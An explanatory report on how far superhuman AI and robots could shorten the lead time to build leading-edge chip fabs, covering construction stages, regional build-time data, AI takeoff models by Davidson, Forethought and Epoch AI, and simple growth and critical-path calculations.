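# How far superhuman AI and robotics could shorten the time to build leading-edge chip fabs

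## What a fab is and how its lead time is counted

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs make the processors that train and run AI systems. Each costs more than $20 billion, according to figures from the engineering company Exyte cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. A fab's lead time is the time from the decision to build it to volume output, which for these fabs is usually three to five years.

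Fab lead times have become a point of dispute in forecasts about AI. Sufficiently capable AI, with robots, could build fabs that make more chips to run more AI. Some analyses of explosive economic growth assume that superhuman AI and capable robots would cut the lead time to months, making this feedback loop fast. Some chip engineers respond that physical waiting times and scarce machines leave little to cut. Published figures for "how long a fab takes" range from 19 months to ten years, largely because they measure different things.

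### How a fab turns wafers into chips

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs, with room for a few dozen large chips or many hundreds of small ones. The fab builds up the chips in layers. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer. Others coat the film with a light-sensitive material and project a pattern onto it, a step called lithography. An etching machine removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it bare, and further machines clean the surface, polish it flat and measure it. The wafer then repeats these steps for the next layer. The layers with the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A leading-edge chip goes through a thousand steps or more, so the wafer cycle time, from blank silicon to finished chips before packaging, is measured in months.

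The industry calls each of these machines a tool. The typical large fab that Exyte describes holds about 2,000 tools in a 40,000-square-metre cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered to keep out particles that would ruin a chip. Each tool needs around 50 connections for power, water, gases and the like, or about 100,000 in total. The site has to be large, free of vibration and well supplied with water and electricity. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites estimates that a fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes.

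Dust, drifting tools and small misalignments spoil some of the chips on every wafer. The share of chips that work is called the yield. In the simplest textbook model, yield equals e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. With one fatal defect per ten square centimetres, the yield is about 90 percent for a chip of one square centimetre and about 45 percent for a large AI processor of eight square centimetres. A new process starts with many defects. Engineers reduce them by running wafers, measuring them, finding the faults and changing the process. Each such round is called a learning cycle.

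Each generation of chip manufacturing process is called a node. Names such as "3-nanometre" no longer correspond to the size of any particular part of the chip. The leading-edge node is the most advanced one in volume production. At Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, that has been the 2-nanometre process since the last quarter of 2025.

### From the decision to volume output

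A fab project begins on paper, with permits and design. Exyte's estimates for this stage and for construction, in months, differ a good deal by region:

| Region | Permits and design | Construction begins in month | Construction lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

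Each total is the month in which construction begins plus the construction time, so the later design work overlaps with building. In 2017, the US president's science advisers reached a similar figure of 12 to 18 months for permits on larger fab projects, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental assessments.

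Construction covers the building's shell and the cleanroom inside it. Exyte estimates the labour at 30 to 40 million working hours. The builders use about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 83,000 tons of steel and about 9,000 kilometres of wiring. Taiwanese builders work around the clock, unlike American and European ones, which explains part of the gap between 13 and 24 months. The structure takes only $4 billion to $6 billion of the budget, and most of the rest goes to tools.

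Crews then install the tools. An EUV machine alone arrives in 40 freight containers, as VerWey notes, and has to be assembled, connected and calibrated. During qualification, which follows installation, engineers check that every tool works within its limits, then run test wafers through the whole sequence until the chips meet the specification. Companies seldom publish separate durations for installation and qualification, but TSMC's second fab in Arizona gives an indication of how long they take together. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in mid-April, chief executive C.C. Wei said that construction was already complete. By mid-October, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026), crews were still moving in and installing tools, and volume production was due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan. The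 time from finished building to volume production is therefore about 15 to 17 months, or more if the builders finished well before April, and installation takes at least six of those months.

The last stage is the ramp, which begins with volume production and in which the fab raises its output and yield. Wei put it at one to two years, on top of two to three years to build. TSMC's 2-nanometre process shows that the ramp is gradual even for the most experienced manufacturer. TSMC declared high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025. The process did not appear in TSMC's revenue breakdown for the first quarter of 2026, then made up 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8 percent in the third, as Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports.

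### Where the clock starts and stops

The best historical data come from VerWey, who studied the roughly 635 greenfield fabs (fabs on new sites) built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan averaged 584 days, Taiwan 654 and the Americas 736, and the US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. These figures exclude permitting before construction and the ramp after production starts. They also include many fabs far simpler than today's leading-edge ones, so they are a low estimate of the full lead time for a leading-edge fab.

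Sources disagree about what Exyte's totals cover. Tom's Hardware presents 38 months as the time to build a US fab, while TrendForce (2025), reporting the same remarks by Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz, counts from permits and blueprints to the beginning of production. Both readings lead to similar totals. If the 19 and 38 months end with an empty building, adding the 15 to 17 months of the Arizona case puts the start of volume production at about three years in Taiwan and four and a half in the United States. If they end with first production, adding Wei's one to two years of ramp gives about two and a half to three and a half years in Taiwan, and four to five in the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate four to five years for a new leading-edge fab and about two for a major upgrade of an old one, but they concede that both ends of their count are vague. It starts when investors can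 credibly signal that they will pay, and stops somewhere between the first chips and full capacity.

The date of a public announcement is a poor starting point for counting a fab's lead time. In April 2026 TSMC's Wei told analysts that a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan would reach volume production in the first half of 2027, less than 15 months later. In October he announced another Tainan fab for the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). TSMC may have begun work on either project long before it told investors, and the April fab joins an existing cluster, so these dates don't show that the company can build a fab from nothing in little over a year.

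Lead time also depends on the builder's experience. Elon Musk plans to build Terafab, a fab complex in Texas, with Tesla and SpaceX. He aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though Observer notes that he admitted considerable uncertainty. A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects such a project to take five to ten years. Musk's dates would match the pace of an experienced builder, but it is too early to tell whether he can meet them.

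### Build time, node development, output and doubling time

The time to build a fab is different from the time to develop a new node. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, the successor to the 2-nanometre process, then building the capacity and ramping it up, takes five to seven years. Most of the learning cycles for a node happen on development lines, before any large fab runs it. By July 2026, A14 test wafers already had a yield close to 90 percent on a 256-megabit memory circuit, with trial production due in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A fab that copies an existing process skips most of this development. The second Arizona fab will run the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC has had in volume production since late 2022, so its schedule consists almost entirely of building, equipping and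 qualifying the plant. AI could therefore speed up node development without shortening the construction schedule.

Output is a separate matter again. TSMC sorts its fabs into three sizes, with capacities of about 10,000, about 25,000 and more than 100,000 wafers a month. A bigger fab, or a larger number of them, gives more chips per month once it runs. It does not give the first chip sooner. Suppose that a fab takes 30 months from the decision to its first finished wafers, and then climbs steadily over 18 months to 25,000 wafers a month:

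| Months after the decision | Wafers a month, one fab | Wafers a month, ten fabs begun together |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | first wafers | first wafers |
| 39 | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| 48 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Building ten fabs at once instead of one multiplies output by ten after month 30 but adds none before then. The first wafer comes sooner only if a stage of the project is shortened. In practice, ten simultaneous projects would compete for the same crews and tools, so the first wafer might well come later.

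The doubling time of world capacity depends on the lead time and on how many fabs companies build in parallel. A simple case shows how. Suppose that the industry orders a new wave of fabs each time the last wave reaches full output, and that each wave multiplies total capacity by m. With a lead time L, capacity doubles every L × ln 2 / ln m. If L is four years and each wave doubles capacity, the doubling time is also four years. If each wave multiplies capacity tenfold, it falls to about 14 months, and no single fab has gone up any faster. (Whether anyone could find the tools for a tenfold wave is another question.)

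In practice, waves also overlap. TSMC has nearly 20 fab and packaging projects under way at once. It has spread its 2-nanometre family over six or more construction phases at several sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and Wei expects that family's capacity to more than double in 2027. This is one company's newest node, growing from a small base, so we can infer little from it about the world total. But it does show that capacity can double in a year even though every fab takes at least three to build, provided that work on the fabs began early enough. If demand jumped unexpectedly, the new fabs ordered in response, however many there were, would add no wafers for the whole of the build time.

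### Three levels of automation

How much AI could change this depends on how much of the work it takes over. This report considers three levels, each of which includes the one before. At the first level, AI does all cognitive work, meaning everything a person can do at a computer, including preparing building plans and permit applications, purchasing, scheduling, writing tool software and analysing defects. People still do the physical work and organise it on site much as they do now.

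At the next level, AI also directs human workers. It follows the work through cameras and sensors and tells each person what to do, step by step, so that newcomers can do jobs that now take years of practice. Blaschitz says Taiwanese crews can work from less detailed blueprints because they know every step. AI guidance might give crews elsewhere some of that advantage.

At the highest level, robots do all physical work, from pouring concrete to assembling and repairing tools, so the number of available people no longer matters. Exyte's 30 to 40 million hours equal 15,000 to 20,000 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Robots could also work through the night on sites where people do not. Every stage would still have a time floor, which is the time that no amount of labour, money or planning can remove with a given technology.

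In late 2026 none of these levels exists. The best AI systems carry out long software and research tasks largely by themselves, but people still set the aims and often have to step in. General-purpose robots remain mostly in trials and narrow jobs. Inside a fab, specialised machines already carry and process the wafers, while people install, maintain and repair the tools. On the April call, Wei described the shift from AI that answers queries to AI that acts on commands as a source of demand for chips. He still said that fabs take two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts". Blaschitz recommends that builders today use a digital model of the plant so that engineers can find faults before construction begins, which is a more modest step than any of the three levels.

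## The fab delay in models of AI takeoff and growth

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it, and then surpasses people. Its speed depends partly on the supply of computing power, or compute, so modellers have to assume how quickly chip production can expand. They can represent fab lead times as a delay before a better kind of chip becomes available, or as a limit on how fast the number of chips grows. So far, they have handled both fairly roughly.

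### A wait for better chips

Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy built one of the most detailed takeoff models. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His central estimate is about three years, according to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

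The model turns on effective compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Its growth rate is the sum of three others:

growth of effective compute = growth of spending on chips + growth of calculations per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Davidson simplifies by treating spending as the number of chips and calculations per dollar as the quality of each chip. Fabs therefore affect both. Better algorithms run on existing chips, so they need no new fab.

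For chip quality, the model has a setting called the "hardware adoption delay", the number of years between a chip's design and its commercial release. Davidson's best guess is one year, which averages over improvements that existing production lines can make at once (zero years) and those that require a new fab (2.5 years). Readers can change the setting in the online version that Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced. Because the model tracks each year's chip output and the total stock, a new design needs further months or years after release to make up a significant share of the world's compute.

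Davidson meant 2.5 years as the cautious value, but for a leading-edge fab it is near the fast end of today's range, even in Taiwan. A sudden rise in demand could lengthen the wait, because toolmakers might have to build new factories of their own before anyone could equip the new fabs. Davidson agreed that this was possible when a reader asked about it in the discussion under *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post introducing his draft. He also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

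The delay matters because the model's hardware feedback is otherwise very strong. Davidson estimates that for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, calculations per dollar doubled about 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort between 2006 and 2022. He assumes that about 70 percent of the research input is cognitive labour, which AI could take over, and the rest is physical equipment. That leaves 5.2 × 0.7, or about 3.6 doublings of chip quality for each doubling of AI research effort. Progress would accelerate at any value above one, because better chips run more AI researchers, who then need less time for the next doubling. Davidson notes that in practice the time needed to print the new chips would slow this feedback, so he gives it less weight than the software feedback.

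### Growth in the number of chips

Fab build times also inform the model's estimate of how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as it could. Davidson had no direct evidence for this, so he compared several growth rates and took a rough range from each:

| Comparison | Growth per year | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
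| Munitions output in wartime | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Number of fabs, if it doubles in the time one fab takes to build | 14–35% | 10–25% |

These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the rate. The last row comes from a quick search that found build times of two to five years. Davidson gave the semiconductor revenue figures the least weight and averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges to get 22 percent, a doubling time of a little over three years. He would be surprised by anything above 40 percent, a doubling in under 21 months, because chip production is so complicated and needs such specialised workers.

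He also said that equating doubling time with build time felt aggressive. The two can differ in either direction, depending on how many fabs companies build at once. More importantly, the model does not calculate the growth rate from build time, which is only evidence for what the rate should be. If AI cut the build time from three years to six months, chip production in the model would still grow at 22 percent unless someone changed the rate by hand.

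AI does raise the growth rate of chip production indirectly. Davidson assumes that when AI speeds up growth in the whole economy, the growth rate of chip production rises by the same number of percentage points. If world growth rose from 3 to 5 percent a year, chip production would grow by 24 percent a year instead of 22. On his simplified figures, AI's contribution overtakes the original 22 percent once AI has automated about 45 percent of cognitive tasks. In hardware and software research, the equivalent point comes at about 25 percent. With full automation, AI would contribute around 50 points, and the number of chips would double in just under a year.

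Davidson calls this assumption conservative, since demand for chips would presumably pull AI labour into chip production ahead of other industries. But the treatment is generous in another respect, because the extra growth begins as soon as the economy speeds up, with no delay for building the extra fabs.

The model does recognise that thinking alone cannot replace equipment. Astral Codex Ten describes the dispute as one between believers, who expect a very capable AI to find quick ways round physical obstacles, and sceptics, who expect millions of AI researchers to do everything possible with existing chips and then sit idle until the next fab opens. Davidson represents the dispute with a parameter, ρ, in a standard economic formula. In its simplest version, with physical capital K and cognitive work C each mattering equally and each starting at 1, output is

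Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which he considers typical of comparable cases in economics. If K stays at 1 and C grows without limit, the term with C shrinks to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−2) = 4. An unlimited amount of thinking with today's machines would therefore raise output about fourfold, and Davidson gives the same figure for the world economy. So a shortage of fabs can severely limit output in this formula, but the formula has no time variable and can't be used to estimate how long the shortage would last.

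Slides about the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the time to build new fabs as one reason progress might slow after AI can do every cognitive task. They nonetheless include a guess that superintelligence would more likely than not follow within 12 months, mainly through better software. No one can build a leading-edge fab that quickly. If the guess is right, the first superhuman AI would run on chips from fabs that were already working or well under construction, and the fab delay would mainly affect how much of it people could run in the following years.

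### Three feedback loops with different lags

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives lead times a more prominent place. It separates three ways in which AI could help produce more capable AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the like. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of producing more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs.

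| Loop | Main lags | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into fabs (months) and printing chips (many months) | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Building new fabs (years) | About 80% | About 10^5-fold using energy captured on Earth |

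With all three loops running, the estimated chance of acceleration rises to about 90 percent. Forethought describes these numbers as very rough. They leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so its real estimates would be lower.

The production loop has the longest lag but is the most likely to accelerate, because acceleration depends on how much output grows when inputs grow. If robots can build every kind of physical capital, including more robots, then doubling the inputs doubles the output, which is the borderline between slowing down and speeding up. Any improvement in the robots themselves then makes the loop accelerate. In research, doubling the inputs may not double the output, because ideas may get harder to find. The main threat to the production loop is that raw materials become scarce and take more work to extract, but Forethought argues that innovation has historically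 more than made up for this.

We can't infer from this how fast the loop would be when it starts. If chip output took 4 years to double, then 3.6 years, then 3.2, its growth would be accelerating throughout, but it would still take almost 11 years to grow eightfold. The 80 percent estimate is therefore compatible with a production loop that matters little for a decade.

Forethought does expect the lags to shrink. Its essay includes a caption saying they might get shorter as AI drives technological progress, and an appendix explaining why. The parts of the process with short lags would be automated first, producing more capable AI that would then help shorten the remaining lags. Lags also vary within each loop. Fabs can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an improvement from ASML requires building and installing new lithography machines. In chip production, speeding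 up the final assembly of parts into a fab would have an effect much sooner than automating the toolmakers' suppliers and the factories that supply them.

How much difference this would make depends on how far software gets first. Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate. All three loops have to run, so growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and takes off only later.
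- In the bumpy scenario, software improves effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. The hardware loops start somewhat slowly some time afterwards.
- In the rapid scenario, software brings a millionfold improvement or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the lags so much that the hardware loops are fast from the beginning.

A fab delay of several years is central to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, while the rapid one requires that delay to have largely disappeared. But Forethought doesn't estimate how much shorter a fab project could become or which stages would shrink. The closest it comes to evidence is the example of fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and therefore their brains, in days. Forethought argues from this that very fast doubling of computing hardware is physically possible, though it concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software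 as a chip can. The example is little help in estimating how soon anyone could replace a process that depends on EUV machines and a thousand or more steps per wafer.

### Lead times and cautious investors

A delay can also slow growth by making investors wait for information, which is the mechanism that Epoch AI examined in 2025. In principle, investors who believed in AI could pay for a thousandfold expansion of compute at once. Epoch AI expects them to expand in steps of about ten times, deploy the resulting AI, see what it earns, and only then commit to the next step. Each step therefore takes at least as long as the slowest thing it requires, and larger steps require slower things:

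| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting processors | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying processors | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading an existing fab on a large scale | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

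The amounts are an AI company's total spending on compute, not the price of the item in the first column. Epoch AI's two years for an upgrade cover 12 to 18 months for tool delivery, mostly from ASML, plus installation and ramp-up. Its four to five years for a new fab cover about three years of construction, based on Arizona, plus permits and other preparation.

The lead time rises from nothing at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps. Epoch AI's rule is therefore that every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year, though near the end of the same essay it treats the addition as eight months and allows that it might be only four. Its example uses the full year. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time and was increasing it about 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030,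 but the lengthening lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Epoch AI acknowledges that builders can sometimes beat the usual lead times. xAI, for example, completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the normal one to two years. With substantial automation, robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, but Epoch AI calls this very speculative and doubts that lead times will fall enough to prevent a slowdown. Colossus also has limited relevance to fabs, because a data centre consists largely of finished equipment and needs no long qualification or ramp.

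Superhuman AI might weaken this mechanism more easily than it could speed up construction. Investors wait because they don't know how much more compute will earn. If AI were already earning enormous sums, or if someone could reliably predict its earnings, investors could order several steps at once. They would still have to wait out the physical lead time, but only once, rather than once per step.

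GATE, an economic model of AI automation that Epoch AI also developed, illustrates what can happen when a model gives little weight to such delays. Its results imply that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be best. Epoch AI doubts this conclusion, partly because the returns are uncertain and partly because GATE does not very explicitly represent delays that must occur one after another. For the second reason, Epoch AI expects the economic effects to be more moderate than GATE predicts.

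### How a delay limits growth

A simple equation shows how much a shorter fab lead time could speed up growth. Let K(t) be the world's chip-making capacity at time t. Suppose that the industry continually orders new capacity in proportion to what it has, at a rate a per year, and that each order takes L years to deliver. The capacity added now then depends on how large the industry was L years ago:

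K′(t) = a × K(t − L)

where K′(t) is the rate at which capacity grows. To find the steady growth rate g, suppose that K grows as e^(gt). The left side becomes g × e^(gt), and the right side becomes a × e^(gt) × e^(−gL). Dividing both by e^(gt) gives

g = a × e^(−gL)

The unknown g is on both sides of the equation, but it can be found quickly by trial and error. If a = 1, the industry orders as much new capacity each year as it already has. With L = 3 years, g is then about 0.35, because e^(−0.35 × 3) is also 0.35, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.35, or about 2.0 years. With L = 6 months, g is about 0.70 and the doubling time is about 1.0 years.

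Cutting the delay sixfold, from three years to six months, only halves the doubling time. With a three-year delay, the fabs opening today were ordered when the industry was 35 percent of its current size. With a six-month delay, they were ordered when it was 70 percent of its current size, so each year's additions are twice as large relative to existing capacity. The additions can't become much larger, because even with no delay the industry would add only what it orders, and capacity would double every 0.7 years. Faster growth also offsets part of the gain from a shorter delay. At the old growth rate, the industry six months ago would have been 84 percent of its current size, rather than 70 percent.

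The result depends a great deal on the order rate:

| Order rate a, per year | Doubling time with L = 3 years | With L = 6 months | With no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 3 months | 25 days |

When orders are small, shortening the delay makes little difference, because the industry isn't trying to grow quickly. Davidson's 22 percent growth rate is close to this case. With a three-year delay, it requires ordering about 43 percent of existing capacity every year, and cutting the delay to six months would reduce the doubling time from about 3.2 years to 1.9. The delay matters much more if AI and robots allow orders of ten times existing capacity every year. Even then, capacity would still double in under a year with a three-year delay, as long as orders stayed that large relative to capacity.

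These calculations hold a fixed while L falls, which may be wrong. A construction crew, human or robotic, that finishes a fab in six months instead of three years can begin six times as many in the same period. If a shortage of crews limits orders, a therefore rises from 1 to 6, and the doubling time falls sixfold, in proportion to the delay, from 2.0 years to about 4 months. If the supply of EUV machines limits orders, faster construction produces no more of them, so a stays at 1 and the doubling time only halves, to 1.0 years.

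Steady growth rates also hide the wait at the beginning. Suppose that the industry has been standing still with no fabs under construction, and that the arrival of superhuman AI prompts it to start ordering at a = 1. Capacity, as a multiple of the starting level, would then develop as follows:

| Years after ordering begins | L = 3 years | L = 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
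| 3 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 50.4 |

With the long delay, capacity doesn't grow for the first three years. After four years, the industry with the short delay has about six times as much capacity as the one with the long delay, although its capacity doubles only twice as fast. Over the few years that most takeoff forecasts focus on, the initial wait probably matters more than the eventual doubling time.

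### Limits of the equation

The equation gives every project the same delay, but real fabs open at different times and ramp up gradually. Upgrades to existing fabs would also add some capacity during the initial wait. However, L has to cover every step between an order and the AI that helps to place the next one, including packaging the finished wafers and installing the chips in data centres with enough power. Builders can prepare the data centres while the fab is going up, but they can't avoid the wafer cycle time, so a fab built in six months would still mean a delay of more than six months.

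The equation also leaves out retirement and improvement. Old fabs wear out or become outdated, which lowers growth. Better chip designs give more compute per wafer, and better software gives more AI from the same compute, so AI capacity could grow much faster than K even before new fabs were finished.

The most questionable simplification is the constant order rate, a. It makes growth settle at a steady pace, whereas Forethought expects the production loop to accelerate, as it would if the order rate kept rising because robots kept getting better at making fabs, tools and more robots. A shortage of tools, materials or land would lower the order rate. The rate also depends on expectations as well as existing capacity, since companies already order fabs years ahead based on forecasts. If they foresaw a takeoff three years in advance and ordered accordingly, a three-year lead time would cause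 no wait when the takeoff came.

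## The critical path and what more workers can shorten

How far AI and robots could shorten the delay L depends on which tasks in a fab project have to wait for others. Ten times as many workers would not finish the project in a tenth of the time, because electricians, for example, can't wire a cleanroom until its walls are up. Planners analyse such dependencies with the critical path method, which engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s.

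### The longest chain of tasks

The planner lists every task, estimates how long it takes and notes which other tasks must finish before it can start. Adding up the durations from the beginning gives the earliest date each task can finish, and so the shortest possible duration of the project. Working backwards from the end gives the latest date each task can finish without delaying the project. The gap between these two dates is the task's slack. The tasks with no slack form the critical path.

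A small example with invented durations shows how this works:

| Task | Has to wait for | Duration in months | Earliest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell of the building | Nothing | 8 | Month 8 | 0 |
| Cleanroom and piping | Shell | 6 | Month 14 | 0 |
| Power substation | Nothing | 11 | Month 11 | 3 |
| Connecting the tools | Cleanroom and substation | 5 | Month 19 | 0 |

The project takes 19 months. Building the substation in half the time would save nothing, because it already has three months to spare. Building the shell in five months instead of eight would save three months, but building it in a week would save no more than that, because the substation would then delay the tools. Speeding up one kind of work moves the critical path to another kind, so robots that put up walls a hundred times faster would not shorten the whole project by the same factor.

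*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides TSMC's building work into three phases. Crews first lay the foundations and put up the steel frame and outer walls. They then install the mechanical, electrical and piping systems, including the cleanroom, and finally connect the tools. The tools are on order during this work, and a late delivery can leave a finished cleanroom empty.

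### More workers and longer hours

A planner can shorten a critical task by paying for more workers, extra shifts or better equipment. The price of each month saved is the cost slope:

cost slope = (hurried cost − normal cost) / (normal duration − hurried duration)

If a cleanroom can be built in six months for $1 billion or four months for $1.3 billion, each month saved costs $150 million. The planner first shortens the task on the critical path that costs the least per month saved, then moves to the next cheapest. Each further month costs more as the cheapest options run out and several paths become critical at once. Once the project reaches its shortest possible duration, more spending can't reduce it further.

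How far along this curve a chipmaker should go depends on what the time is worth. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* puts the cost of delays to several US chip projects at $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a leading-edge fab's cost, so at that rate, doubling the construction budget to finish a year sooner would lose money. It could pay off if superhuman AI made the chips three times as valuable.

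Spending more on workers stops speeding up construction when they get in each other's way. If each worker's output falls linearly as the crew size, N, grows, and reaches zero at a crew of M, when nobody can move, then the site's total output is proportional to N × (1 − N/M). Output peaks at a crew of M/2, and each worker added after that slows the job.

Night shifts add working hours without putting more people on site at once. The midpoint of Exyte's estimate, 35 million working hours, would require about 8,750 people at a time if spread evenly over 24 months of 40-hour weeks. Over 13 months of continuous work, it would require about 3,700. A Taiwanese site could therefore be less crowded than an American one and still finish 11 months earlier. Robots working day and night at human speed could complete the same hours in six months with about 8,000 on site, or in three months with about 16,000.

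So crowding alone doesn't seem to rule out a six-month build. But these figures are averages, and the work is spread unevenly. Much of it probably falls in the period when many trades share the space above and below the cleanroom and each has to wait for the one before it.

Extra workers also need training, which takes up experienced workers' time. At TSMC's first fab in Arizona, a shortage of skilled installers, union protests and unfamiliar safety rules delayed tool installation, according to a TrendForce analysis quoted by TechPowerUp. TSMC has been planning to send more people from Taiwan to work on the cleanrooms and main systems of its next Arizona fabs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). AI guidance for new local workers could help a good deal.

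### Starting tasks before others finish

The other way to shorten a schedule is to overlap tasks that normally follow one another. Builders can pour foundations while engineers are still designing the upper floors. Exyte's US schedule already includes up to six months of such overlap.

Overlapping design and construction risks rework. If a design change moves a heavy tool after building has started, the builders may have to strengthen a finished floor or reroute pipes. Rework usually grows faster than the overlap, because the earlier a crew starts, the less settled its plans are. Suppose an overlap of x months causes x²/12 months of rework. Overlapping by three months then saves 2.25 months, six saves 3, nine saves 2.25, and twelve saves nothing. Better design would make more overlap worthwhile. If AI halved the rework in this example, the best overlap would rise from six months to twelve,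 and the time saved from three months to six.

Chipmakers already reduce rework by copying their previous fabs. The digital model that Exyte's Blaschitz recommends might reduce it further. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* describes its use on a very large German fab, but reports savings in energy and operating costs, not construction time. Even a perfect digital model would not prevent design changes that come from the chipmaker's plans rather than from mistakes. For example, in December 2025 Patel and colleagues thought that TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, would probably run a 7-nanometre-class process, but by April 2026 TSMC was planning to make 3-nanometre chips there.

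Several methods of overlapping suit fabs:

- **Prefabricated modules.** Workshops can assemble racks of pipes, cables and ducts while crews are still laying the foundations. This also takes workers off the crowded site. But engineers have to fix the dimensions earlier, and one wrong measurement can recur in every module.
- **Moving tools in by zone.** Builders can seal off and clean one part of the cleanroom and install tools there while they finish the rest. If the seal fails, dust from drilling and cutting can contaminate the tools, which crews then have to clean and test again. Vibration from nearby construction can also disturb calibration.
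- **Permits before funding.** Epoch AI points out that companies can apply for permits before they have raised the money. An application costs little compared with a fab, so the loss is small if the project falls through. In January 2026 TSMC was seeking permits for its fourth Arizona fab while building the third, according to remarks from its earnings call on the forum SemiWiki.

Governments can also take tasks off the critical path. Singapore offers chipmakers plots that already have power and roads, and even finished buildings with chilled water, gas supplies and protection from vibration, as VerWey describes. In Oregon, Intel received advance approval for a range of changes to a fab, as long as emissions stayed within an agreed limit. The company made 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes that would otherwise have needed separate permits, and saved hundreds of working days.

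### Differences between countries

Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much time better organisation can save, because chipmakers everywhere buy similar tools from the same few suppliers. In the 2010s, new US fabs took 918 days on average from the start of construction to the start of production, while VerWey's figure for Taiwan is 642. The US average had risen by 38 percent since the 1990s, and Taiwan's by only 5 percent, from 610 days. More complex technology can't explain most of the US increase, since Taiwan was building some of the world's most advanced fabs.

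Very large fabs take about as long to build as fabs overall. In VerWey's data, fabs with capacities of at least 100,000 wafers a month took an average of 655 to 731 days, depending on the region, compared with 682 days for fabs of all sizes. Builders evidently handle the extra work by doing more of it in parallel, which suggests that adding robots could help. Even so, China, which built 32 of these very large fabs, took almost two years on average.

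Exyte's more recent figures show a wider gap, with 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Press reports differ on where these counts end, but Exyte says the Taiwanese count ends at handover, when the builder passes the facility to the chipmaker. It is probably safer to assume the US count ends there too, because Exyte builds the facility and the chipmaker still has to get the tools working.

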